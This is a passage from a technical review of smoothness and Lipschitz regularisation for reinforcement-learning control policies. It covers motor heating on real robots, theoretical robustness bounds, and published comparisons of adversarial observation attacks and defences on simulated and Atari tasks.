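| Plain PPO | 8.3% | 2.8% | 4.345 | 6.104 | 40% |
| CAPS | 50.0% | 0% | 0.106 | 0.081 | 60% |
| CATS | 72.2% | 16.7% | 0.106 | 0.105 | 50% |

In simulation, CAPS and CATS also kept the hand within 10 cm of every Reach target, and they were just as smooth on the real arm. Their large gain over plain PPO suggests that smoothing can help a lot when randomisation has not already made the policy less sensitive.

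CAPS produced the smoothest actions on the real arm, with the lowest Sm, but it never kept the hand within 5 cm of the target. In simulation, it had done so in 99.9% of trials. Its remaining errors on the real arm must have come from holding the hand in the wrong place rather than from jitter.

On the cube-placing task, the methods differed by only one or two successes in ten. The arm only had to approach the table and release the cube, so oscillation near the target mattered less. Each method had only one policy on the real arm, so some of the differences may be due to luck in training.

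Randomisation can also make a policy worse. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), who developed the SimpleFlight training method, studied how flight policies transfer to the Crazyflie, a very small drone. Randomising the thrust coefficient, which relates propeller speed to lift, made the policies more robust, but randomising the mass and moment of inertia, which can be measured accurately, made training harder and the policies worse.

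They also kept a smoothness reward based on the difference between consecutive commands. They explain that without such a term, a policy may switch from full thrust to none in a single step, which can work in simulation but make a real drone unstable. Their complete method combined this reward with four other measures, including larger training batches and careful calibration of the simulator. Its tracking error was less than half that of earlier learned controllers.

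### Measured heat and presumed wear

Jitter heats a motor because the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. A steady current of 5 A has a mean square of 25. A current that alternates between 2 and 8 A has the same average, but its mean square is 34, so it produces 36% more heat. Smoothing does not prevent the heat from large steady currents.

Mysore and colleagues state that CAPS significantly reduced motor heating in the drone, but they report current, not temperature. Their claim is consistent with the Neuroflight flights, which overheating cut short. The companion paper also describes noticeably cooler motors and longer flights with its new reward, but it gives no temperature readings either.

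A walking robot's motors can still overheat under a smooth controller. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a Unitree A1 robot walked at 1 m/s with a 3 kg load. A knee motor overheated after about 7 minutes under the baseline policy, even though that policy was trained with penalties on both first and second action differences.

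Qian and colleagues then added a reward term that penalises heating too quickly as a motor approaches 60 °C. With this term the robot walked for more than 26 minutes, until its battery was empty, and every motor stayed below the limit. The starting temperatures differed between the two runs, so the exact gain is uncertain.

In simulation, the new policy held the body higher and tilted it more, which let the legs support the same weight with less torque. It also took more steps per second than the baseline, so the robot stayed cooler because its posture changed, not because it moved more slowly.

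Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when preparing the Unitree Go2-W, a wheeled robot dog, for long outdoor journeys. Rolling on wheels concentrated the load on the hip joints, and with the manufacturer's controller, long continuous operation heated some motors until the robot shut down. Their first learned policy also concentrated heat in a few joints, although its reward penalised changes in the actions.

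A policy trained to lift the robot's feet at regular intervals solved the overheating problem, because it kept the legs from spreading outwards and shared the load between joints. The robot then completed an outdoor route of about 2.8 km without overheating forcing it to stop. The extra leg movements made the motion less uniform but kept the motors cooler.

The same approach works on a robot that resembles an animated character. In *Olaf* (2025), a neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds when the policy had no temperature reward. With the reward, the motor heated much more slowly and averaged 77 °C over the final minute of the test, because the policy relaxed its tracking and held the head closer to horizontal as the motor approached its 80 °C limit.

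The evidence that smoother control reduces wear is weaker. Mysore and colleagues write that CAPS significantly reduced motor wear, but they give no measurements. The claim is plausible, since each rapid reversal puts extra load on mechanical parts. Testing it would require running smooth and jittery controllers on the same task for many hours and comparing the damage. The quadruped runs by Christmann and colleagues lasted six seconds, and even a 26-minute walk is too short to show how long a motor or gearbox will last.

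## When a smooth policy limits the harm of altered observations

An adversary who alters a policy's observations can do harm only by changing the policy's actions, because the true state stays the same. A policy that barely reacts to small changes in its input should therefore be hard to harm in this way. Shen and colleagues make this argument for SR2L. If a policy acts similarly in any two nearby states, its action in the observed state is close to the one it would have taken in the true state. The argument requires no model of how the errors arise, so it covers both random errors and those chosen by an adversary.

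The full argument has three steps:

1. A perturbation of size ε changes the action by at most L·ε, where L is the policy's Lipschitz constant.
2. A small error in the action changes the next state only a little.
3. The return therefore falls only a little.

### From observation to action

The first step is the definition of the Lipschitz constant. A Sandwich network guarantees a value for L, but a training penalty does not.

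Even a true limit restricts only how much the action changes, and large changes are not always the most harmful. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* distinguishes two kinds of attack. An action-difference attack searches for the perturbation that changes the current action most, which amounts to measuring the policy's local Lipschitz constant. A return-minimising attack searches for the sequence of perturbations that lowers the total reward most.

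How much a policy's return falls can depend heavily on how the attack chooses its perturbations. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked an ordinary PPO policy on a simulated walker. Its return was 4,620 without an attack and 4,469 under an action-difference attack. It fell to 914 under an attack that used a learned estimate of the return to choose perturbations within the same limits.

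### From action to return

The second step assumes that the machine responds smoothly to its commands. This assumption fails at contacts, for example when a foot narrowly misses a stair.

Even on a smooth machine, small errors can add up. Suppose a unit change in the command moves the next state by at most B, so each perturbation adds an error of at most B·L·ε. Suppose also that the controlled machine multiplies any existing deviation by at most ρ per step. After t steps, the attacked run has strayed from the original one by at most

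B·L·ε · (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(t−1))

Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021) derive a bound of this form in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*. If the policy's sensitivity stays the same and each perturbation adds an error of 0.001, the bound after 100 steps is 0.01 for ρ = 0.9, 0.1 for ρ = 1 and 2.6 for ρ = 1.05.

Al Makdah and colleagues therefore warn that limiting a controller's sensitivity may not make the machine it controls robust. They also prove an upper bound on the performance loss, and this bound shrinks as L does. However, it requires the machine to be exponentially stable under its controller, meaning that deviations die out at least as fast as a geometric series.

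Errors build up in the same way in imitation learning, where they come from imperfect copying of an expert instead of false sensor readings. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of a run, even if both the machine and the expert are smooth and stable. If the machine may be unstable, no learning method can rule out this growth.

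If an attack changes each observation by at most ε, a policy with Lipschitz constant L stays within L·ε of its intended action in every state. In this respect the attack is a milder problem than imitation learning, where the copying error is known to be small only in the states the expert visits.

The third step also requires a reward that changes gradually. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, give the lunar lander as an exception. Its reward varies smoothly during flight, but landing brings a single large reward and crashing a single large penalty. A tiny deviation near the ground can determine which one the policy receives.

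### The state-adversarial bound

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that needs neither a smooth machine nor a smooth reward. In their model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, an adversary may replace each state s with any state ŝ from a permitted set around it. For a policy that draws its actions at random, they state that

max [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

α = 2 · (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · R_max

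Here V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s without an attack, Ṽ(s) is the return under the worst possible attack, and R_max is the largest absolute reward. The maximum on the left is over all states, and the one on the right is over all states and permitted replacements.

D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no action can come from both.

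The machine's dynamics need not be smooth because the proof uses the probability that the attacked and unattacked policies choose different actions, rather than the distance between those actions. If D_TV is at most p, the random draws can be paired so that both policies choose the same action with probability at least 1 − p. The two runs are identical until the policies first choose different actions, and the bound allows for the worst possible outcome after that.

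With a discount factor of 0.99, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so α is 19,802 · R_max. Discounted returns lie between −100 · R_max and 100 · R_max, so no policy can lose more than 200 · R_max. The bound is therefore informative only if D_TV is below about 0.01 in every state.

### Checking the constant

The published constant is slightly too small. Zhang and colleagues base their proof on a result by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. As *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes that result, its first term has a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which the proof leaves out. Restoring it gives

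α = 2 · R_max/(1 − γ)²

or 20,000 · R_max at a discount factor of 0.99.

A simple example confirms the correction. A machine earns a reward of 1 per step until it takes a wrong action, and −1 in that step and every later one. Without an attack, the policy never takes the wrong action. An attack makes it do so with probability p per step, so D_TV is p. The loss of return is then exactly

2p / ((1 − γ) · (1 − γ(1 − p)))

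| Chance of a wrong action per step | Actual loss | Published bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.1998 | 0.1980 | 0.2000 |
| 0.001 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 100.5 | 198 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 183.5 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

In the first row, the actual loss exceeds the published bound. The error is only 1% and has no practical importance.

The example also explains why the bound is so loose for most machines. The bound has to cover machines that never recover from a single wrong action, and for them it is nearly exact when p is small. Most robots can correct a slightly wrong command in the next step. If each wrong action reduced the reward by 2 units and had no later effect, a 1% chance of error would lower the return by 2 instead of 100.5.

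### What the bound requires of a policy

For a policy that adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to its action, the bound can be written in terms of sensitivity. If the attack shifts the mean action by d, D_TV is about 0.4 · d/σ when d is small. Zhang and colleagues give twice this value because they leave out a factor of one half that they use elsewhere, but the omission only rescales the penalty they derive.

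In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) replace d with L·ε, which makes the bound on the loss proportional to the policy's Lipschitz constant, L. If σ is 0.2 and the adversary can change the observation by 0.1, the bound is informative only when L is below about 0.05. The Sandwich policy that swung up a pendulum had a limit on L of 4, 80 times as high. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose in practice.

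Robot policies are usually deterministic once training ends, and for a deterministic policy the bound is useless. If altering the observation changes the action at all, even by a millionth, the total variation distance between the two action distributions is 1. The bound is then a hundred times the largest possible loss, however smooth the policy is.

Zhang and colleagues call the distance "malformed" in this case and analyse a policy with normal noise added to its actions. But the bound is informative only if the noise's standard deviation, σ, is at least 40 times the shift in the action. If an adversary can shift a command by 0.01, σ must be at least 0.4. That is very large for commands between −1 and 1, and it would add far more jitter than smoothing is meant to remove.

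The bound is more useful as a guide to training, where it suggests penalising the largest change in the policy's action distribution over the permitted set of altered observations, much as SR2L does. Zhang and colleagues do not present it as a practical guarantee of reward, and write that such guarantees are impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks because the environments are too complex.

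### Does robustness cost performance?

The bound limits only how much return a policy loses under attack, so a policy that loses little can still have a low return. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a machine has three states and two actions, and one action in each state earns a reward of 1. The best policy always chooses that action and has a return of 100. An adversary who can make any state look like any other reduces that return to zero. A policy that ignores the state and picks an action at random loses nothing under attack, but its return is only 50.

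Bukharin and colleagues prove that good policies can also be smooth when the rewards and the probabilities of the next state change gradually with the current state. They also prove a robustness bound of 2·L·ε/(1 − γ)² for rewards of at most 1, where L measures how quickly the action probabilities change with the state. Both results cover policies that choose from a finite list of actions.

Together, the two theorems guarantee very little robustness. For a task with five actions, γ = 0.99, and rewards and transition probabilities that change by at most 1 per unit change in state, the first theorem guarantees that some policy with L of about 16,000 has a return within 10 of the best, which is at most 100. The second theorem then limits the further loss to 10 only if the perturbations are smaller than about 3 · 10⁻⁸. Much smoother policies may well exist, but the theorems do not show that they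 do.

Bukharin and colleagues expect a trade-off in environments that are not smooth. The best policy there may change its actions sharply in response to small changes in observation, but such policies are usually fragile, so a smoother one can get more reward when the observations are altered.

### Smooth commands from a sensitive policy

The argument that smoothness makes a policy robust depends on spatial smoothness. A penalty on differences between consecutive actions, such as the temporal term of CAPS, affects the policy's sensitivity only in the directions in which observations change from one step to the next, and an adversary can alter observations in other directions.

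Suppose a robot has two sensors that measure the same joint angle, with readings y₁ and y₂, and the policy follows the rule

a = y₁ + 50 · (y₁ − y₂)

As long as the sensors agree, the second term is zero, so if the joint turns by 0.01 radians per step, the command changes by 0.01 per step and looks smooth. But if an adversary adds 0.01 to y₁ alone, the command jumps by 0.51, as much as it normally changes in 51 steps.

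Training without sensor noise does not push the policy to unlearn the second term, because that term never affects the reward or the temporal penalty. The theorem about the spatial effect of CATS does not help here, because it covers only states that the machine visits, and the two readings are equal in all of them.

Many observations are closely related, though exact duplicates are rare. For example, a policy given a history of observations receives nearly the same joint angle several times. A commanded speed may stay constant for a whole run, in which case a temporal penalty doesn't measure how strongly the policy reacts to a false speed command.

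Independent sensor noise during training closes much of this gap. If each reading in the example has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the command varies with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The policy's sensitivity can then affect both the temporal penalty and the reward. The spatial term of CAPS has a similar effect because it perturbs every reading.

### Random errors and chosen errors

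Random noise rarely alters observations in the direction that changes the action most. For example, a policy might multiply each of 100 readings by 0.1 and add up the results. If every reading has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the individual errors mostly cancel, and the action shifts by about 0.08 on average. An adversary who may change each reading by at most 0.1 can push them all in the same direction, which shifts the action by 100 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 1.0, more than 12 times as much.

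The adversary needs only the sign of each weight. For a neural network, the gradient of the action with respect to the readings gives these signs, at least for small perturbations.

Tests with random noise can also fail to show which of two policies is more vulnerable. A policy that multiplies a single reading by 1 and does not use the other 99 shifts its action by 0.08 on average under the same random noise, just as the policy above does. But the adversary can shift this second policy's action by only 0.1, a tenth as much as the first policy's.

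The spatial term of CAPS is the same for these two policies, and so is the LCP penalty, because both have a gradient of length 1. SR2L's search for the worst neighbour can distinguish them only if it limits the change in each reading separately. If it limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead, the policies again look equally sensitive.

Attacks on trained policies show a similar gap. The table gives the returns that Zhang and colleagues report for ordinary PPO policies, with errors of up to 0.075 in each normalised reading:

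| Task | No errors | Random errors | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

Random errors lowered Hopper's return by 8%, while the strongest attack lowered it by 77%. The humanoid's return was slightly higher with random errors than without, but the difference was well within the variation between runs. Its policy has 376 inputs, so an adversary can combine many small errors.

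### When lower sensitivity does more harm

The argument also assumes that a less sensitive policy controls the machine just as well. On an unstable machine, this can fail badly. Suppose the deviation x from a target grows by half in every step unless the controller acts:

x′ = 1.5·x + u

The controller observes x with an error d and applies u = −k·(x + d). Its Lipschitz constant is k. Substituting the command gives

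x′ = (1.5 − k)·x − k·d

The error enters through k·d, so a smaller k lets less of it in. But k also determines how much of the old deviation remains. If the error never exceeds D, the largest deviation an adversary can maintain is

k·D / (1 − |1.5 − k|)

for k between 0.5 and 2.5. Outside this range, deviations never die out.

| k | Largest shift in the command for a given x | Largest lasting deviation |
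|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6·D | 6·D |
| 1 | 1·D | 2·D |
| 1.5 | 1.5·D | 1.5·D |
| 2 | 2·D | 4·D |
| 2.4 | 2.4·D | 24·D |

Reducing k from 2 to 1.5 makes the controller both less sensitive and more robust. Reducing it further to 0.6 makes the commands even smoother but quadruples the deviation an adversary can cause. At k = 0.6, each step removes only 10% of the deviation, so the effects of many small errors accumulate, and the worst attack is a constant error. At k = 2, the controller overcorrects, and the worst attack switches the sign of the error at every step.

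The least robust of these three controllers would get the best smoothness score. Starting from x = 1 with no errors, the controller with k = 0.6 outputs the commands −0.6, −0.54, −0.49 and so on. The one with k = 1.5 outputs −1.5 and then 0, a much larger change from one step to the next.

### Why unstable machines need a minimum gain

The gain k sets how strongly the controller responds to a deviation. Without control, the deviation in the example grows by half in every step, so k must exceed 0.5 to shrink it.

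The same limit applies to any policy for this machine, including a neural network. If two runs start at different values of x and the policy's Lipschitz constant is L, their commands differ by at most L times the distance between the runs. After one step, that distance is therefore at least 1.5 − L times as large. If L is below 0.5, this factor is greater than 1 and the runs keep moving apart, so at least one must eventually leave any bounded region.

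The limit often has a direct physical meaning. When a pendulum of mass m and length l leans slightly from upright, gravity pulls it further over with a torque of about m·g·l per radian of lean. A motor that responds with less torque than this cannot bring the pendulum back. For a mass of 1 kg on a 1 m rod, the motor needs at least 9.8 newton metres per radian. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* likewise found in experiments that an intermediate limit worked best for a pendulum.

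Lower sensitivity is less dangerous on a machine that does not run away by itself. Al Makdah and colleagues trained controllers to imitate an expert that kept a simulated vehicle on a path. Without control, the vehicle coasts at a constant speed. The expert's Lipschitz constant was 0.51, so a controller whose constant was limited to 1 could copy it exactly. A controller limited to 0.1 followed the path less accurately, but wrong position and speed readings hardly made it worse, while they did degrade the controller limited to 1.

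Al Makdah and colleagues conclude that improving a controller's performance without observation errors makes it less robust to them. This holds for the vehicle but not for the unstable example, where raising k from 0.6 to 1.5 improves both performance and robustness.

The unstable example also contradicts a stronger claim by Pedley and colleagues, that pruning (setting some of a network's weights to zero) never makes a policy less robust. They infer this from a proof that pruning never raises their upper limit on the loss under attack, but the actual loss can rise while the limit falls. Suppose a network produces the gain of 1.5 as the sum of two parts, 0.6 and 0.9. Pruning the 0.9 part lowers the policy's Lipschitz constant by 60% but raises the largest lasting deviation from 1.5·D to 6·D.

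Pruning can also go too far. In experiments on a simulated walker, robustness rose at first but collapsed once more than half of the weights had been removed.

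## Attack tests on smooth controllers

The results of attacks on smooth controllers depend heavily on how the perturbations are chosen. A policy can keep almost all of its return under one attack and lose two thirds of it under another with perturbations of the same size.

### How the attacks work

At each step, an action-difference attack searches for the perturbation δ, of size at most ε, that maximises

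‖π(s + δ) − π(s)‖

usually by projected gradient ascent, the method SR2L uses to find the worst neighbour. The attacker needs the policy network but no knowledge of the machine or the reward.

A return-minimising attack must also take into account how the machine responds over the whole run. This can work in several ways:

- If the simulator and the reward are differentiable, gradient descent through the simulated run can adjust many perturbations together.
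- Robust Sarsa, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, trains a new critic on runs of the fixed policy. At each step it searches for the false observation that leads the policy to the action with the lowest estimated Q in the true state.
- The attacker can be a second policy that learns by reinforcement learning to lower the return of the first. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes two versions. One outputs the perturbation itself. The other outputs a harmful action, and a gradient calculation then finds a perturbation that pushes the policy towards it.

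None of these methods is guaranteed to find the worst sequence of perturbations, so the policy's return under them is an upper bound on its return against a perfect attacker.

An action-difference attack can miss how the effects of sensor errors accumulate over time, as the unstable machine from the previous section, x′ = 1.5·x + u, shows. With a gain of k = 0.6, a sensor error of size D shifts the command by 0.6·D whether the error is positive or negative, so the attack scores both signs equally. But an error that keeps the same sign builds up to a lasting deviation of 6·D, while one that switches sign at every step causes a deviation of only about 0.3·D.

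An action-difference attack is an especially weak test of SR2L and similar methods, because their training minimises the quantity that the attack maximises. A good result mainly confirms that training reduced this quantity. The remaining changes in action may be small but still do a lot of harm if an attacker times them well.

### SR2L under random and action-difference perturbations

Shen and colleagues tested SR2L on the simulated tasks Swimmer and HalfCheetah. They shifted each sensor reading by up to ε, which they raised in increments. The shifts were chosen either uniformly at random or by ten steps of gradient ascent on the difference between the policy's outputs for the original and shifted readings. Each policy completed ten runs in each condition.

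Return fell under both kinds of perturbation, but more slowly with SR2L than with plain TRPO. Under large perturbations, return also varied less from run to run with SR2L. DDPG gave similar results whether the penalty applied to the policy or to the critic. Shen and colleagues plot these results but don't list the numbers.

The attack uses the same objective and number of steps as the training penalty. It may also have been weaker against the smoother policies. If the test used the same step size as training, the search would have hardly moved from its starting point when the policy was smooth, so the SR2L policies would have faced perturbations closer to random noise than the plain policies did.

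A later comparison found no such benefit. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* trained policies to imitate experts and attacked them with a network that had learned to change their actions as much as possible. It compared plain imitation with an adapted version of SR2L and with a network whose training penalises the product of its layers' limits until that product falls below a chosen value. The paper calls this network LipsNet, but it is closer to Liu-Lipschitz than to the LipsNet of Song and colleagues. The table gives the average return when each reading could shift by up to 0.03:

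| Task | Plain, no attack | Plain, attacked | SR2L, attacked | Limited layers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,340 | 889 | 873 | 1,094 |
| Walker | 4,378 | 1,394 | 1,379 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5,399 | 2,348 | 2,430 | 3,548 |

SR2L was no more robust than plain imitation, even against the kind of attack it trains for. On Hopper it also did worse under random noise, with a return of 1,507 compared with 2,087 for plain imitation. The adapted version of SR2L may have been less well tuned than the original. Limiting the layers helped on all three tasks and hardly changed the return without an attack, but the policies still lost between a third and two thirds of their return when attacked.

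Robust Sarsa, another attack tested on the same policies, barely affected returns on two of the tasks. On Walker, the plain policy's return was 4,378 without the attack and 4,377 with it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Robust Sarsa cut a plain walker's return by 80%, although with a somewhat larger perturbation of 0.05. The attack was probably weak in the imitation study, since a simpler attack of the same size did far more damage. Withstanding a return-based attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the attack also works well against an unprotected policy.

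### Attacks on the return

Zhang and colleagues provide a clearer comparison of the two kinds of attack. Their method SA-PPO adds to PPO a penalty on the largest change in the policy's mean action over all permitted observations. This is almost the same penalty as in SR2L. One version of SA-PPO finds the worst observation by noisy gradient ascent. The other uses convex relaxation, which computes an upper limit on the change without searching. The table shows the returns of the convex version:

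| Task | Training | No attack | Action-difference attack | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Plain PPO | 3,168 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,704 | 3,443 | 1,236 |
| Walker | Plain PPO | 4,620 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Walker | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,343 | 2,168 |
| Humanoid | Plain PPO | 5,271 | 1,140 | 1,036 |
| Humanoid | SA-PPO | 6,401 | 6,380 | 4,707 |

On Hopper, the action-difference attack lowered SA-PPO's return by 7%, while Robust Sarsa lowered it by 67%. Testing with the action-difference attack alone would have made the policy look nearly immune. The penalty still helped against Robust Sarsa on every task, and it helped most on the humanoid, where the version with gradient ascent lost 6% of its return.

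The same idea works for policies with one fixed action per state. SA-DDPG penalises the largest distance between the actions in the true and the altered state. Zhang and colleagues trained each method eleven times per task, ran five attacks, and reported the policy with the median return under the strongest attack. These are the results for DDPG and for SA-DDPG with convex relaxation:

| Task | Largest shift per reading | DDPG, no attack | DDPG, attacked | SA-DDPG, no attack | SA-DDPG, attacked |
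|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.2 | 1,487 | 142 | 2,254 | 1,820 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,302 | 606 | 3,128 | 1,202 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.3 | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reacher | 1.5 | −4.4 | −27.9 | −5.2 | −12.4 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 1,870 | 790 | 4,540 | 1,986 |

The benefit ranges from complete protection on the inverted pendulum to almost none, in relative terms, on Walker. Both policies lost more than half of their return on Walker, and SA-DDPG scored higher under attack only because its return was much higher before the attack.

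Training on attacked observations without a smoothness penalty worked badly in these tests. When PPO was attacked during half of its training steps, its return on Hopper fell to 174 even when it was tested without an attack. Newer methods of this kind do better. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that its SAC-based policies withstood learned attackers on HalfCheetah even without a robustness penalty, although one variant performed much worse on Ant.

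### Thousands of attackers

Learned attacks depend on their settings, so a policy can look robust because the attacker was trained badly. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) reduced this risk by training 2,328 attackers, each with different settings, for each method and task. Of these, 432 used Robust Sarsa, 600 learned to output perturbations, and 1,296 learned to output harmful actions. Each attacker was tested against the policy in 1,000 runs.

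One of the methods was the penalty from SA-PPO with a fixed weight. Another, RaC-SA, adjusts the weight during training. It estimates an upper limit on the return the policy could lose under attack, and raises the weight when this limit exceeds a permitted share of the return. The table gives the return without an attack and under the most damaging family of attacks:

| Task | Fixed weight, no attack | Fixed weight, attacked | RaC-SA, no attack | RaC-SA, attacked |
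|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 | 3,796 | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | 3,555 | 1,129 | 2,276 | 1,074 |
| Walker | 6,129 | 401 | 5,763 | 3,866 |

With a fixed penalty weight, the walker lost 93% of its return. In earlier tests by Zhang and colleagues, a walker with the same kind of penalty still had a return above 2,000 at the same perturbation size. The larger number of attackers explains part of this gap, but the policies also differed. Andam and colleagues first selected policies by their return without an attack, which may have favoured light penalties. RaC-SA's result on Walker supports this explanation, because RaC-SA uses the same kind of penalty and kept two thirds of its return.

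The permitted loss in RaC-SA also needs tuning. On Walker, the return under the Robust Sarsa attack was 4,858 when the designer allowed a loss of 10%, but 1,679 with 50%. These percentages are targets rather than guarantees, because training drops one term of the upper bound on the loss and estimates the rest.

Andam and colleagues also combined the smoothness penalty with methods that account for an action's consequences. One of these, WocaR-RL, favours actions that still lead to a good return if later observations are false. Under attack on Walker, its return fell from 6,403 to 185 without the penalty and from 4,800 to 4,444 with it.

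To explain this result, they prove that the loss under attack is at most the WocaR-RL objective plus a multiple of the smoothness penalty, so reducing only one of these terms does not prevent the other from growing. They also derive the same corrected constant for the state-adversarial bound as in the previous section.

The experiments did not include plain PPO, so they do not measure the effect of the smoothness penalty alone. Testing this thoroughly also takes a lot of computation. The attackers for one method on one task took about 1,382 processor-hours, and the whole evaluation took about 33,000.

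### A pendulum attack through the simulator

A pendulum is simple enough for a more direct attack. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester used a differentiable simulator of the pendulum to calculate how each false reading would affect later reward. They divided each run into four windows of 50 steps and used gradient descent to find the most harmful perturbations in each window, with a limit on their Euclidean length. Unlike an action-difference attack, this method can find perturbations that have less immediate effect but do more harm a second or two later.

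One study compared ordinary networks with networks made of Sandwich layers, training ten policies for each limit on the Lipschitz constant and averaging the results over 1,024 starting states. The ordinary policy had sharp boundaries where its torque switched from one extreme to the other. The Sandwich policy with a limit of 4 had visibly softer boundaries and earned almost the same return without an attack.

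At an attack size of 0.11, the ordinary policy could no longer hold the pendulum upright, but the Sandwich policy still could, with only small oscillations. The same happened when there was no attack but the readings arrived 0.1 seconds (two control steps) late.

Policies with lower measured Lipschitz constants withstood both attacks and delays better, until the Lipschitz limit reached 3, which was too strict for the task. Tuning does not explain the Sandwich networks' advantage, because Barbara and colleagues tuned the training settings for the ordinary network and reused them for the Sandwich networks.

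This is the most direct evidence that a smooth policy can resist an attack on its return. However, it comes from a machine with one joint, and the gradient search may have missed more harmful perturbations, especially ones whose effects take longer than the 2.5-second window to appear.

### Attacks in Pong

Barbara and colleagues used the video game Pong for their second experiment. Its actions are discrete, so the test provides no evidence about jitter in motor commands, but it compares several kinds of layer under the same attacks. The game is not differentiable, so they used action-difference attacks.

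Robustness here is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the policy lose on average, in a game with scores from −21 to 21. The table gives this size for random noise, for an attack limited in Euclidean length, and for an attack limited in how much it can change each pixel. Higher values mean a more robust policy.

| Policy | Measured Lipschitz constant | Score, no attack | Random noise | Euclidean attack | Per-pixel attack |
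|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation, limit 60 | 24.7 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 9.8 | 0.21 |
| Spectral normalisation, limit 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| Cayley, limit 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Sandwich, limit 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 | 2.01 |
| Sandwich, limit 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich, limit 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

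A Euclidean attack of size 19.5 beat the unconstrained network, while beating the Sandwich policy with a limit of 10 took one larger than 200. The successful attacks on the Sandwich policy altered the image in recognisable ways, making the opponent's paddle appear elsewhere and partly hiding the puck.

Low sensitivity alone did not make a policy robust. With a limit of 60, spectral normalisation produced a policy about thirty times less sensitive than the unconstrained network, yet an attack half as large could beat it. This policy barely won without an attack, so even a slight disturbance could make it lose. Policies trained with spectral normalisation at limits of 20 or less had not learned the game, so there was no working policy to attack.

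Two policies, one using spectral normalisation and the other Sandwich layers, both with a limit of 100, had almost the same measured Lipschitz constant. The spectral normalisation policy looked slightly more robust under random noise, but this ranking was misleading, because the attack needed to beat the Sandwich policy was twice as large as the one needed to beat the spectral normalisation policy.

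### SortRL's tests

Nie and colleagues tested SortRL, which also chooses from a list of actions. All their attacks limited the change in each reading or pixel.

SortRL was tested on four classic control tasks (CartPole, Acrobot, MountainCar and LunarLander). The attack used ten steps of gradient ascent to find perturbations to the observations that would change the policy's choice of action. The largest permitted perturbation was raised from 0 to 0.2 in steps of 0.02. As it increased, SortRL's return generally fell more slowly than that of the PPO policy it had learned to imitate, and its advantage was clearest above 0.1. Without an attack, SortRL did slightly worse than the PPO policy on MountainCar and LunarLander.

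They also tested it on four Atari games, with attacks that changed each pixel by at most 1, 3 or 5 brightness levels out of 255. The table compares SortRL at 5 levels with DQN, a standard algorithm for choosing among discrete actions, and with SA-DQN, which adds a penalty like that of SA-PPO:

| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, attacked | SA-DQN, no attack | SA-DQN, attacked | SortRL, no attack | SortRL, attacked |
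|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0 | 30.0 | 27.7 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 | 0 | 45,870 | 3,350 | 43,697 | 40,905 |
| Pong | 21 | −20.9 | 21 | −19.8 | 21 | 21 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 | 0 | 1,238 | 1,130 | 1,324 | 1,318 |

SortRL also withstood attacks on Jumper and Coinrun, two games with procedurally generated levels. On Jumper's training levels, the attack with 5 brightness levels reduced PPO's score from 8.7 to 3.4, while SortRL's stayed at 9.1. On new levels, however, SortRL scored only about 4.7 with or without the attack, so it was robust to altered pixels but still played unfamiliar levels poorly.

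Nie and colleagues then raised the limit to 15 levels on BankHeist and 20 on Freeway and added stronger attacks. One tried several random starting points and kept the perturbation with the lowest estimated Q, or expected return. On Freeway at 20 levels, SortRL still scored 27.2, against 21.2 for the best earlier method.

SortRL's guarantee does not depend on which attack is used. In at least 99.69% of its decisions in the four Atari games, the gap between the two best action scores was too large for any change of one brightness level per pixel to alter the choice. Even a perfect return-minimising attack of that size could influence only the remaining decisions.

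### Methods tested only with random noise

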